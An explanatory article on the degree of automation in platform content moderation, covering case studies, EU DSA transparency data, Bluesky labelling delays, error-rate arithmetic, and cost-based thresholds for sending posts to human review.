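# Choosing the degree of automation in content moderation: fully automated, semi-automated or human-reviewed decisions

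## What degrees of automation are there, and where can a person stand in the process?

Content moderation means applying a platform's rules, and the law, to what people post on it. Large platforms all leave part of this work to software, but the amount varies greatly. A program may only sort a queue of complaints for a moderator, or it may find a post, remove it and penalise the account before any person has looked. The *degree of automation* is how much of a moderation decision a platform leaves to software, from none to all of it. A platform can choose one degree for spam and another for political speech.

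A video from Pakistan went through many of the automated and human steps that can be involved in moderating a post. On May 16, 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted the video, which showed a politician speaking in the country's parliament, on its Facebook page. Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) quotes him as saying that conditions would not improve until Pakistan hanged 50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges and 50 bureaucrats. He compared this to an ancient Egyptian custom of sacrifice to calm the flooding Nile, and included himself among the guilty. Users shared the video about 20,000 times. What happened next is known in some detail because the case went to the Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews a selection of Meta's moderation decisions and can overrule them.

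### One post, step by step

The first stage is detection. Meta's automated systems flagged the video as possibly breaking the rules 45 times between June and September 2023, creating reports that sent it for review, according to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). Two of those reports reached the moderators who handle posts in bulk. The Board did not report what happened to the other 43.

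One moderator found nothing wrong with the video, but the other found that it broke Meta's rule against violence and incitement. For most accounts the second verdict could well have meant removal, but this outlet belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives posts from certain accounts an extra round of review, so the video stayed up while it waited. Meta's policy and subject experts, who had more time to consider context than the bulk reviewers, finally cleared it. They found that the outlet was reporting a speech, which the rule allows, and that the talk of hanging was hyperbole. Meta itself referred the case to the Board, which agreed in April 2024. Human review alone does not guarantee a good decision, since two people applied the same rule to the same video and disagreed.

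If the experts had decided the other way, a sanction would have followed. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on the duties of platforms, requires companies to file a record of each restriction in a public database. Removal is the best-known sanction, but the DSA Transparency Database's *API and Schema* also lists demoting posts so that fewer people see them, labelling them, restricting them by age, blocking interaction with them, cutting off payments and suspending accounts. The Oversight Board warned in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that automated enforcement moves so quickly that violations can pile up and get an account disabled.

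After a sanction, the platform must notify the user, in the EU through a *statement of reasons*, and the user can appeal. EU law does not let platforms decide appeals by software alone. Users can also have a say earlier, because changes Meta made at the Oversight Board's urging let them add context the software may have missed or edit a post before an automated removal.

### Finding a post and judging it are separate jobs

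In a *fully automated decision*, software finds the content and acts on it without a person looking first. In a *semi-automated decision*, software flags, ranks or recommends, and a person decides. In a *human-reviewed decision*, a person judges the content on its merits, with or without help from software. A decision is often both semi-automated and human-reviewed, as with the Pakistani video, where software raised the flags and people then weighed the speech. If the person merely confirms what the software proposed, the decision is semi-automated but not human-reviewed.

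One of the Oversight Board's earliest cases involved a fully automated decision. An Instagram user had posted a picture with Portuguese text showing symptoms of breast cancer, with visible nipples in five of its eight photographs. Meta's rules allowed this for medical purposes, and the words "Breast Cancer" were at the top of the image, but a program trained to find nudity removed it. Meta later improved how its software detects such context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 more posts to human review instead of having the software remove them. Meta had therefore lowered the degree of automation for those posts without changing any rule about nudity.

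Detection and decision can be automated to different degrees, but public figures can make the two easy to confuse. *Uses of Automated Systems*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), cites a figure that more than 94% of the videos YouTube removed between April and June 2021 came from "automated flagging". This figure describes detection and doesn't show how many of the videos a person then watched. The EU's DSA Transparency Database requires platforms to state whether detection was automated and, in a separate field, whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. In the sample record in its documentation, an outside organisation reports the content and no software detects it, but the decision is partly automated.

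In the reverse of the Pakistani case, a person detects the content but no person makes the decision. A Facebook user reported an audio clip that purported to catch two politicians in Iraqi Kurdistan discussing election fraud, and Meta closed the report without any human check, according to Tech Edition's *Meta slammed by Oversight Board for ‘incoherent’ handling of AI-manipulated content*. A decision to leave content up, like this one, does not produce a statement of reasons, because those statements cover only restrictions.

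Software can also influence decisions that it does not make. The TSPA guide describes programs that merge duplicate reports, send posts to reviewers who read the language, and rank reports by how likely and how severe the violation is (*triage*). If reviewers never clear the queue, the reports at the bottom go unreviewed, just as if software had dismissed them.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

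Engineers and lawyers distinguish three positions a person can hold. A human *in the loop* takes part in each decision, a human *on the loop* supervises a system that runs by itself, and a human *in command* decides what the system is for and whether to use it. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists all three as ways to secure oversight. *Human Agency and Oversight* defines being in the loop as being able to intervene in every decision cycle, which in many cases is "neither possible nor desirable".

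Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the picture of a loop with the question of whether a decision would be made if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a gate. If the decision would go through regardless, and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a switch. They point to an older ten-step scale of automation on which "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time" are neighbouring steps. For a platform with a backlog, the difference between these steps is large. When moderators fall behind, posts stay up if removal needs approval, as the Pakistani video did during its extra review, but come down if moderators have only a veto.

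Supervision also differs by timing. Someone watching a dashboard can still stop an individual removal, while someone auditing last week's removals can only change how the system treats later posts. A reviewer who hears appeals doesn't fit neatly into either role, because they can reverse an individual decision, but only after it has taken effect. Baum and Laux would probably say that the reviewer's position depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The reviewer is outside the original removal process, but is a gate if the appeal counts as a separate process and nothing is restored until they act.

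*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the human in command as determining the high-level functioning of the AI. A person in this role may never see a post. Mark Zuckerberg exercised this kind of control over a vast number of future decisions when he announced in January 2025 that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down.

None of these positions guarantees that the person exercises real judgement. *Rubber-stamping* is when a person formally decides but in practice approves whatever the software proposes. A moderator who must click "approve" on every removal is in the loop by any definition, but Baum and Laux argue that the moderator provides no oversight if the clicks involve no real judgement. A well-prepared supervisor with only a veto may protect users better. The EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, reaches a similar view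 in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and uses the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

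### Three kinds of tool

*Hash matching* is the oldest and simplest of the main techniques. A program reduces an image or video to a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that someone has already judged to break a rule. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, traces its use to YouTube's Content ID, announced in 2007 for copyright, and PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009 to find child sexual abuse material. The technique is very good at finding copies but poor at finding anything else. After a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million re-uploads within days, and its systems blocked 1.2 million of them at upload. But users made more than 800 distinct edits of the footage, and according to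 the TSPA guide, even a watermark or a change of size made detection harder for YouTube.

In hash matching, a person judges the content first, and the software then repeats that judgement, including any mistakes. If Meta had added the Pakistani speech to a hash bank based on the second moderator's decision, the software could have removed every other news outlet's copy.

A *classifier* can assess posts that nobody has seen before. Engineers train a model on a large body of content that moderators have already judged, so that it reproduces their verdicts. The model then gives each new post a *score* for how likely it is to break the rule, based on how closely it resembles the unacceptable posts. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* notes that this gives a "veneer of neutrality" because no person judges the new post, although the model learned from people's judgements and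 can carry their biases. The platform sets a *threshold* and either acts on posts that score above it or sends them to a person. Many systems have two thresholds. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that sent content to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and removed it automatically only at a very high one. The range between the two is the *review band*. Where to set the thresholds depends as much on costs as on technology, as discussed later.

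A *large language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can apply a written policy directly. The platform gives the model the policy and a post, and asks whether the post violates the policy. To change the rule, staff rewrite the text, whereas a classifier would usually need new labelled examples. The model can also give a reason for its answer, though that reason need not be what actually produced the answer. By January 2025, Meta was using such models for a second opinion on some content before it took action. If the first opinion came from a classifier and no person reviews the post, the decision is still fully automated. Meta has since announced plans to use more advanced AI models across its moderation. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Oversight Board's co-chairs see possible gains, including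 fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but they are uneasy about language models effectively deciding what speech stays up without human rights at the core of the decision.

### Counting errors, and what rarity does to them

All of these tools make two kinds of error. A *wrongful removal*, or false positive, is action against content that broke no rule. A *missed violation*, or false negative, is rule-breaking content that stays up. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the tool flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. *Accuracy* is the share of all posts that the tool classifies correctly. Kayyali warns that a platform which calls its classifier "99% accurate" could mean any of these measures, and that the differences between them can be enormous.

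Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 3,000 break a rule. A classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts.

- It correctly flags 90% of 3,000 posts, which is 2,700, and misses 300.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the 997,000 harmless posts, which is 9,970.
- In total it flags 12,670 posts, so its precision is 2,700 / 12,670, or about 21%.

Almost four in five of the classifier's flags are wrong. Its accuracy is still 98.97%, because the 987,030 harmless posts it doesn't flag all count as correct answers. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99.7%, even though it would catch no harmful posts (a recall of zero).

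Nothing is wrong with the classifier that was not already in the two percentages. The low precision comes from how rare violations are. One percent of a very large number of harmless posts is simply more than 90% of a small number of harmful ones. If *p* is the share of posts that break the rule, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

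Keeping *r* at 90% and *f* at 1%, and changing only how common violations are, gives this:

| Rule-breaking posts per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 9,700 | 73.6% |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 9,970 | 21.3% |
| 300 | 270 | 9,997 | 2.6% |

The top row shows roughly what a developer would see when testing on a sample of half violations and half harmless posts. The same software can be much less precise on a live platform, where violations are rare. To reach 90% precision with 3,000 violations per million posts and the same recall, it would have to cut its wrong flags from 9,970 to 300, which means flagging 0.03% of harmless posts instead of 1%.

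The effect of a wrong flag depends on the degree of automation. If the platform automatically removes every post the classifier flags, it removes 2,700 violations but also wrongly removes 9,970 other posts. If it sends the flags to moderators instead, they have to review 12,670 posts, most of them harmless, and the result depends on how well they do it. Moderators who approve every flag without checking it wrongly remove the same 9,970 posts. Even careful moderators cannot catch the 300 violations the classifier missed, because those posts never enter the queue. Someone else has to find them, usually a user who has already seen the post and reports it.

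## How much moderation is automated today, and how reliable are the figures?

Platforms in the European Union now declare their degree of automation in the statement of reasons they file in a public database for each restriction, and in periodic reports that give totals. According to the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 43% of the 3.8 billion statements that 367 platforms filed over 180 days recorded a fully automated decision.

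That figure is weak evidence about social media. Two of the three most common violations it covers are prohibited or unsafe products and breaches of consumer information rules, which are mainly problems for online shops. The eight largest social networks filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, which would be about a sixth of the total if volumes have stayed similar. The figure also gives every statement equal weight, whether it concerns a fake handbag or a politician's speech.

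*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines those 630 million statements platform by platform and compares them with the reports for the same six months, which were the first to follow a common EU template.

### What the platforms declare

In the database, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation. For 99% of its statements, Pinterest declared that the decision was partly automated but that software had not detected the content. Facebook and Instagram, which share Meta's guidelines, systems and moderators, marked none of their decisions as fully automated. YouTube, LinkedIn and Snapchat fall between TikTok and X.

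The table lists these declarations alongside the number of actions each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its own rules. The counts in the database and the report should match.

| Platform | Automation declared in the database | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Pinterest | 99% partially automated decisions | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
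| Facebook | none fully automated | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | none fully automated | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| YouTube (ads) | far less than in its report | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| YouTube (user posts) | far less than in its report | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | close to its report | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | far less than in its report | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
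| X | almost none | none | 20.9 million |

The counts in Meta's reports and statements match fairly well, but the two sources differ on automation. The reports describe extensive fully automated moderation, while the statements contain none. When Trujillo and colleagues treated partially automated decisions as fully automated, the difference for Facebook became fairly small. Meta's statements therefore probably label as "partially automated" much of what its reports call fully automated, though the data cannot show why.

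Part of the trouble is that neither the database nor the reports firmly define "automated". In the database, platforms choose one of three levels of automation for each decision, while in the reports they count the actions they took solely by automated means. Suppose a moderator judges one image and software then removes 10,000 copies of it. One company could call those removals fully automated because nobody looked at the copies, and another could call them partially automated because a person made the original judgement. Removals like these might explain Pinterest's odd figures. Its reports show very high levels of full automation, and its typical restriction applies to a post about a year old, which would fit software removing old copies.

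Any overall figure depends heavily on how companies label their decisions. At most a third of the eight platforms' statements record a fully automated decision. But Meta and Pinterest together filed 406 million of the 630 million statements, and if they chose a different label, the share could rise to a large majority without any change in how anyone moderates.

X's statements cover only illegal content, nearly all of it synthetic media such as deepfakes, and X filed roughly one statement for every hundred actions in its own report. X also declares that people made practically all of these decisions on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The database's sample record gives dates without times, so "zero delay" here means the same day. A moderator can act on a single post that quickly, but it is much harder to believe that moderators found and judged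 over 200,000 deepfakes without ever needing until the next day.

This problem is not new. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and found that X reported zero delay and 99% human decisions, the same pattern as in the database's first months in 2023. They also found errors elsewhere. On one day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements that dated the moderation before the post. These were only about 0.1% of TikTok's statements that day, but a basic check would have caught them.

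### Inferring automation from speed

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes a log of the labels its moderation service applies to posts, so researchers can study automation there without relying on the company's word. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides the post, puts a warning in front of it or just shows the label. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected the log for 2025 and retrieved the posts behind 10.7 million labels. After discarding posts with unusable timestamps, they measured the time between each post and its label. They assumed that software applied the labels that arrived in large numbers within seconds, and took delays of hours or days as a sign of human moderators.

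| Label | Posts | Median delay | Middle half of delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7,198,690 | 5.5 seconds | 2.8–9.8 seconds |
| Sexual | 2,200,976 | 6.2 seconds | 3.3–11.1 seconds |
| Nudity | 267,334 | 8.1 seconds | 4.6–33.9 seconds |
| Self-harm | 9,972 | 10.2 seconds | 5.7–19.0 seconds |
| Takedown | 213,677 | 8.5 hours | 7.3–9.7 hours |
| Rude | 219,557 | 8.4 days | 1.4–15.7 days |
| Threat | 11,601 | 10.8 days | 3.6–20.5 days |
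| Sexual art ("sexual-figurative") | 131,891 | 10.8 days | 1.3–43.1 days |
| Intolerant | 37,894 | 13.0 days | 4.0–47.0 days |

Most labelling on Bluesky appears to be automated, since about 94% of all labels belong to kinds with a median delay of around ten seconds or less. This high share mostly reflects two labels, "porn" and "sexual", which account for 90% of the total. People seem to do most of the labelling for insults, threats and discrimination.

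Bluesky's own transparency report largely supports this reading. According to the company, moderators apply the "rude", "threat" and "intolerant" labels by hand, along with 18% of "nudity" labels and 8% of "self-harm" labels. The minority of nudity labels applied by hand also shows in the delays, since the slowest 5% took at least 32 days.

A very short delay is good evidence that no person looked first, because people can't review millions of images with a typical delay of under six seconds. A long delay is weaker evidence of human review, because it includes the time before anyone reports a post and the time the report spends in a queue. If nobody reports a post for a week, even an instant decision by software will look slow. For example, Bluesky's 2025 report lists no manual use of the label for sexual art, despite the long delays. According to an earlier report, Bluesky mostly applied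 that label after users appealed because software had mistaken drawings for something else, so some of the delay is the time users took to appeal.

The takedown label is also hard to interpret. Half of these labels arrived between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post, which is a narrow range if people were working through a queue. Only about 31,000 of the roughly 210,000 posts were distinct, and one decision applied to many copies would produce this pattern.

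*Trading nuance for scale*, an analysis of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, found a strong correlation between speed and automation. But it relied on the platforms' own declarations of automation, whose accuracy is in doubt. The evidence from Bluesky is stronger because its public timestamps are precise, though its results cannot be assumed to hold for Facebook or TikTok.

### Accuracy figures that measure different things

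The law also requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rates of their automated systems, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

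Six of the eight platforms reported overall precision of at least 94% and recall between 73% and 99%. Facebook reported accuracy of 100%, precision of 96% and recall of 52%. These numbers can all be true because violations are rare, so missing nearly half of them barely lowers accuracy. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for user posts and 99.96% for ads. The gap is so large that the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

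Some platforms cannot have calculated these scores on ordinary posts. TikTok reported accuracy of 91.8%, precision of 97.6% and recall of 93.8%. At that recall, its software catches 938 of every 1,000 violations and misses 62. At 97.6% precision, it also wrongly flags about 23 other items, which brings the errors to 85. Accuracy of 91.8% means that those errors are 8.2% of all items, so the total is about 1,037. Roughly 96% of the items TikTok counted therefore broke its rules, a far higher share than in a normal stream of uploads.

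TikTok's description of the same numbers suggests the reason. *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, from Mobile Marketing Reads, reports that TikTok said its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that it later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. The "recall" in the EU template therefore seems to be the share of known violations that software handled before a person did. It measures the degree of automation and leaves out violations that nobody found.

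Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These scores cannot all describe the same set of items, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 89.6% or higher, even if every unflagged item were a missed violation. Snapchat may have averaged or sampled the three scores differently. It published a second version of the report on 1 April 2026, about a month after the first.

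Bluesky provides a rare outside comparison of automated and manual labelling. Singh and colleagues reviewed 1,000 labelled posts and judged 90% of those with automated types of label to be harmful, against 76% of those with manual types. They saw replies without the surrounding conversation, which probably made the moderators look worse than they were. In a separate random sample of 1,000 posts, they found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six. This is a recall of 22%, but the true figure could be quite different because the sample contained so few harmful posts. Seventeen of the 21 missed posts were of kinds that Bluesky leaves to human moderators, who mostly see only what users report or software flags.

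To see why software had missed some images, the researchers ran lookalikes of labelled posts through the rules Bluesky had made public in 2024. They found 36 harmful images that Bluesky had not labelled and that those rules did not flag. In 22 cases, the classifier detected something but its score was below the threshold. In the other 14, the high scores were in categories that the rules did not cover.

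### How many people are left

Very large platforms must also report how many moderators they have and which languages they know. TikTok had 3,738 people moderating for the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). That was 64 more than in the previous half-year but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported for the first half of 2024. Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024) reported that TikTok had no dedicated moderators for Maltese or Irish, even with the larger workforce it had in 2024. The company was then cutting its English, French and German teams and adding moderators without a specific language.

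YouTube declared 6,024 language-independent moderators for the second half of 2025, without explaining what they do. Meta counted all of its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% work exclusively in it. Some of Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers also handle posts from outside the EU. X listed more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators in total. Adding up the moderators listed for each language overstates the workforce, because a person who knows three languages can be counted three times.

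Because a language with few posts may need few moderators, *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the declared numbers of moderators with estimates of how much people post in each language. Relative to the volume of posts, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic have far fewer moderators than English. On smaller platforms, millions of EU users have no moderator for their national language. For those users, a "human-reviewed" decision may be made by someone who relies on a translation.

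### What an outsider can safely say

The figures are clearest for TikTok, whose statements and report both indicate that about nine in ten of its restrictions take effect before any human review. Meta certainly uses full automation extensively, but its two accounts of its moderation don't allow a reliable percentage, and it has since begun moving review work to large language models. X's statements are too few and too implausible to show how it moderates content.

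Statements of reasons cover only restrictions, so even perfect ones could not show what share of all moderation decisions platforms automate. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, propose checking the statements against the platforms' internal records, which regulators and approved researchers can request under the DSA. Until someone does this on a large scale, nearly every percentage for the big platforms depends on how the company labels its own decisions.

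## How does a platform set the line between automatic action and human review?

A platform's engineers have to decide at which scores software removes a post, at which it leaves the post alone, and at which a person takes over. If they can measure the harm of each kind of error and the effort of a review on a common scale, they can calculate the best thresholds with simple algebra. Applying those thresholds is harder, because scores are often poor estimates of probability and platforms usually have more doubtful posts than their reviewers can read.

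### From costs to thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks a rule, *a* the cost of a wrongful removal, *b* the cost of a missed violation and *h* the cost of a human review, all in the same unit. For each post, the platform can compare the average cost of its options:

- Removing the post costs *a*(1 − *p*), because removal is a mistake only if the post is harmless.
- Leaving it up costs *bp*, because that is a mistake only if the post breaks the rule.
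- Sending it to a reviewer who never errs costs *h* either way.

Without reviewers, removing a post has a lower expected loss than leaving it up when *a*(1 − *p*) < *bp*, where *p* is the probability that the post violates the rules, *a* is the loss from a wrongful removal and *b* is the loss from a missed violation. This rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 10 and *b* is 5, the threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67. Because a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a missed violation in this example, removal is better only when the post is more than twice as likely to violate the rules as to comply with them.

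If the platform adds perfect reviewers at a cost of *h* = 0.5 per post, leaving a post up costs less than reviewing it when *bp* < *h*, or when *p* is below *h*/*b* = 0.10. Removing it costs less than reviewing it when *a*(1 − *p*) < *h*, or when *p* is above 1 − *h*/*a* = 0.95. Posts with *p* between 0.10 and 0.95 make up the review band. For a post with an even chance of breaking the rule, leaving it up would cost 2.5 on average and removing it would cost 5, compared with 0.5 for a review.

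*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost model behind this reasoning to Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern recognition in general. The "reject option" means that the machine gives no answer, not that it rejects a post. This is the best choice whenever the expected cost of the machine's best guess exceeds the cost of not answering. On a platform, the post then goes to a human reviewer.

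Each edge of the human-review band depends on only one kind of error. As long as the band exists, the harm of a missed violation affects only how unlikely a violation must be before the platform can ignore the post, not where automatic removal should begin.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *h* | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
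| Missed violations ten times as costly | 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Wrongful removals five times as costly | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Reviews four times as costly | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reviews so costly that the band vanishes | 10 | 5 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly clear 5% of violations and wrongly remove 5% of harmless posts. A review then costs *h* + 0.05(*bp* + *a*(1 − *p*)), which in the example comes to 1 − 0.25*p*. This is less than the cost of either leaving the post up or removing it only when *p* is between about 0.19 and 0.92, a narrower band than before. If reviewers simply approve the software's decisions, the platform bears the cost of all the software's errors plus the cost of the review, so by this arithmetic review is never worthwhile.

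The band disappears when its two edges meet. Setting *h*/*b* equal to 1 − *h*/*a* gives *h* = *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is 3.33 in the example. If a review costs more than that, full automation is cheapest at every score. The limit falls to 3.0 if reviewers err 5% of the time.

A more accurate classifier also reduces human review, because it gives more posts a score close to 0 or 1. Fewer posts then land in the band, even though its edges stay where they were. Cheaper software can also replace reviewers for the posts that remain. For example, a language model might give a second opinion for 0.01 and err 10% of the time, twice as often as the reviewers. For a post with *p* = 0.5, the model costs 0.76 on average, errors included, and the reviewer costs 0.875. The model is cheaper across the whole band. This assumes that its errors are unrelated to those of the first classifier, which is doubtful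 if both learned from similar data. Still, the lower cost is a reason a platform might replace people with less accurate software. The band widens again only if errors become more costly, or reviewers become cheaper or more careful.

### When a score is not a probability

These thresholds work only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 95% of the posts that score 0.95 break the rule. Many models produce scores that look like probabilities but are far too extreme.

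In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven public safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful. All six models were overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of items with similar confidence, ranged from 13 to 37 percentage points. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) found gaps from 3 to 19 points among eight models on a single moderation dataset. A platform that switches models but keeps its old thresholds could therefore unintentionally change how much it automates.

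*Temperature scaling* partly corrects overconfidence. Engineers convert the probability to log-odds, divide by a fixed number called the temperature, and convert the result back to a probability. They choose the temperature that best fits a sample of items with known answers. Hu found that the best temperatures were between 2.7 and 9.0, and that this correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. At a temperature of 2.7, a score of 99% becomes about 85%, and at 9.0 it becomes about 62%. Under the example costs, the platform would automatically remove a post with an uncorrected score of 99%, but would send it to a reviewer after either correction.

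Temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't help a model that is most confident about the posts it gets wrong. Hu tested the ordering by giving the least confident half of the items to a hypothetical reviewer and counting the errors in the other half. The error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B but was still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, even though OLMo had nearly the best calibration of the six models. OLMo also missed 54% of the harmful items, so a well-calibrated model can still moderate poorly.

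Balanced samples like Hu's distort calibration as well as inflating precision. If the classifier otherwise behaves the same, a post that scores 95% after calibration on a balanced set has only about a 5% chance of breaking a rule on a live platform where 3 posts in 1,000 do. In the example, the right action for that post changes from automatic removal to leaving it up without review. Engineers therefore need to calibrate on data close to live traffic and recalibrate when the traffic changes.

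*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta calibrated many "risk models" at once, each of which scored posts for one type of violation, such as nudity or hate speech. Some were machine-learning models and others were hand-written rules, so a score of 0.8 from one did not mean the same as 0.8 from another. The system compared each model's past scores with the severity that reviewers had found, rescaled the scores accordingly, and used the highest rescaled score for each post. It updated the scales every five minutes. This let engineers add a new model quickly, for example when users posted racist comments about Black footballers using emojis that were harmless in other contexts.

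Recalibration needs fresh verdicts from reviewers, so a new model can't be assessed if none of the posts it flags reach them. Avadhanula and colleagues therefore scored models with little evidence generously, so that some of their posts were reviewed partly to test the model. In a trial in August 2021, with the number of reviewers fixed, the system increased the value of the reviews by 13% on Meta's own measure. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 25.2%. The researchers estimated that matching the gain under the old system would have taken about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year.

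### When there are too few reviewers

Although the formula treats *h* as a fixed price, a platform can't always buy one more review, because the number of reviewers is fixed in the short run. In December 2021, Meta's roughly 15,000 reviewers were looking at over 2 million pieces of content per day, or more than 130 each even if all of them had worked every day.

When reviewers are nearly always busy, each extra post delays many others. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) simulated Facebook's review queues, including a proposal to give a review centre in Texas an additional queue. The share of the Texas reviewers' time spent on posts rose only from 96.4% to 99.6%, but the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. Sending a post to review therefore adds to the harm that other posts do while they wait, so *h* rises and falls with the length of the queue.

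When review capacity is fixed, many posts in the review band will never reach a person, so their order in the queue matters more than the band's exact edges. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and otherwise ranks the post for review by how harmful it is, how fast it spreads and how likely it is to break a rule. In *How Meta prioritizes content for review*, Meta (2024) lists the same factors and explains that its reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of them about minor or clearly harmless posts.

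Avadhanula and colleagues give the formula behind the ranking as it stood in 2022. Meta calculated the value of removing a violating post as

value = (predicted future views + a constant) × severity.

The constant keeps dangerous posts with small audiences from being ranked last. Suppose a mild violation has a severity of 1 and 10,000 expected views, and a grave one has a severity of 10 and 100 expected views. Without a constant, the mild post has ten times the value of the grave one. With a constant of 1,000, both have a value of 11,000. Since a post's audience changes while it waits, the system put the posts whose value was rising fastest at the front.

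Unlike the cost rule, this formula has no *a*. Posts that break no rule have a severity of zero, so a reviewer who clears a harmless post adds nothing to the total. That is reasonable for posts that stay up while they wait, because they have not been wrongly removed. But software removes harmless posts with high scores without putting them in this queue, so their only protection before an appeal is the upper threshold.

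### Letting the system learn when to hand over

Thresholds send a post to a person when the model's confidence is low. It would be better to send the posts that a person is likely to judge better than the model, which are not always the ones with low confidence. A person may also be unsure about a blurry image, while a native speaker may easily spot a slur that the model misses with high confidence. In *learning to defer*, engineers train the system to choose which posts to send to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the approach to papers from 2018 and 2020, and distinguishes it from methods that leave the original model unchanged and only learn when to override it.

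In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) take the second route, training a small statistical model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision is correct. Its inputs include the probabilities behind the answer, the language model's reported confidence, and whether the language model marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. This last signal also helps decide who should get the post, since senior reviewers can handle missing evidence but a gap in the policy needs someone who can rewrite it. Bachar and colleagues found that their method balanced accuracy and cost better than existing measures of uncertainty.

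Their savings figures are less certain than their comparison between methods, because their formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds a cost for every error that goes unreviewed and also gives a credit for every error sent to review, so it favours review more strongly than the rule above. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. If wrongful removals and missed violations cost the same, the band vanishes once a review costs half as much as an error, so under that rule no review would be worthwhile. They report that varying the ratio did not change which methods came out ahead, so the comparison may well hold.

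In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) address the shortage of reviewers. They argue that the usual practice of setting two fixed thresholds wastes reviewers' time. Thresholds based on the average harm of a type of post ignore how much individual posts vary. If nearly all posts of a type are mildly harmful, reviewing them changes little, whereas a type that looks harmless on average may include a few terrible posts that only a person would recognise. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust for the time of day or the news, so too many posts enter the queue on a busy day, and on a quiet day reviewers sit idle while software makes mistakes they could have prevented.

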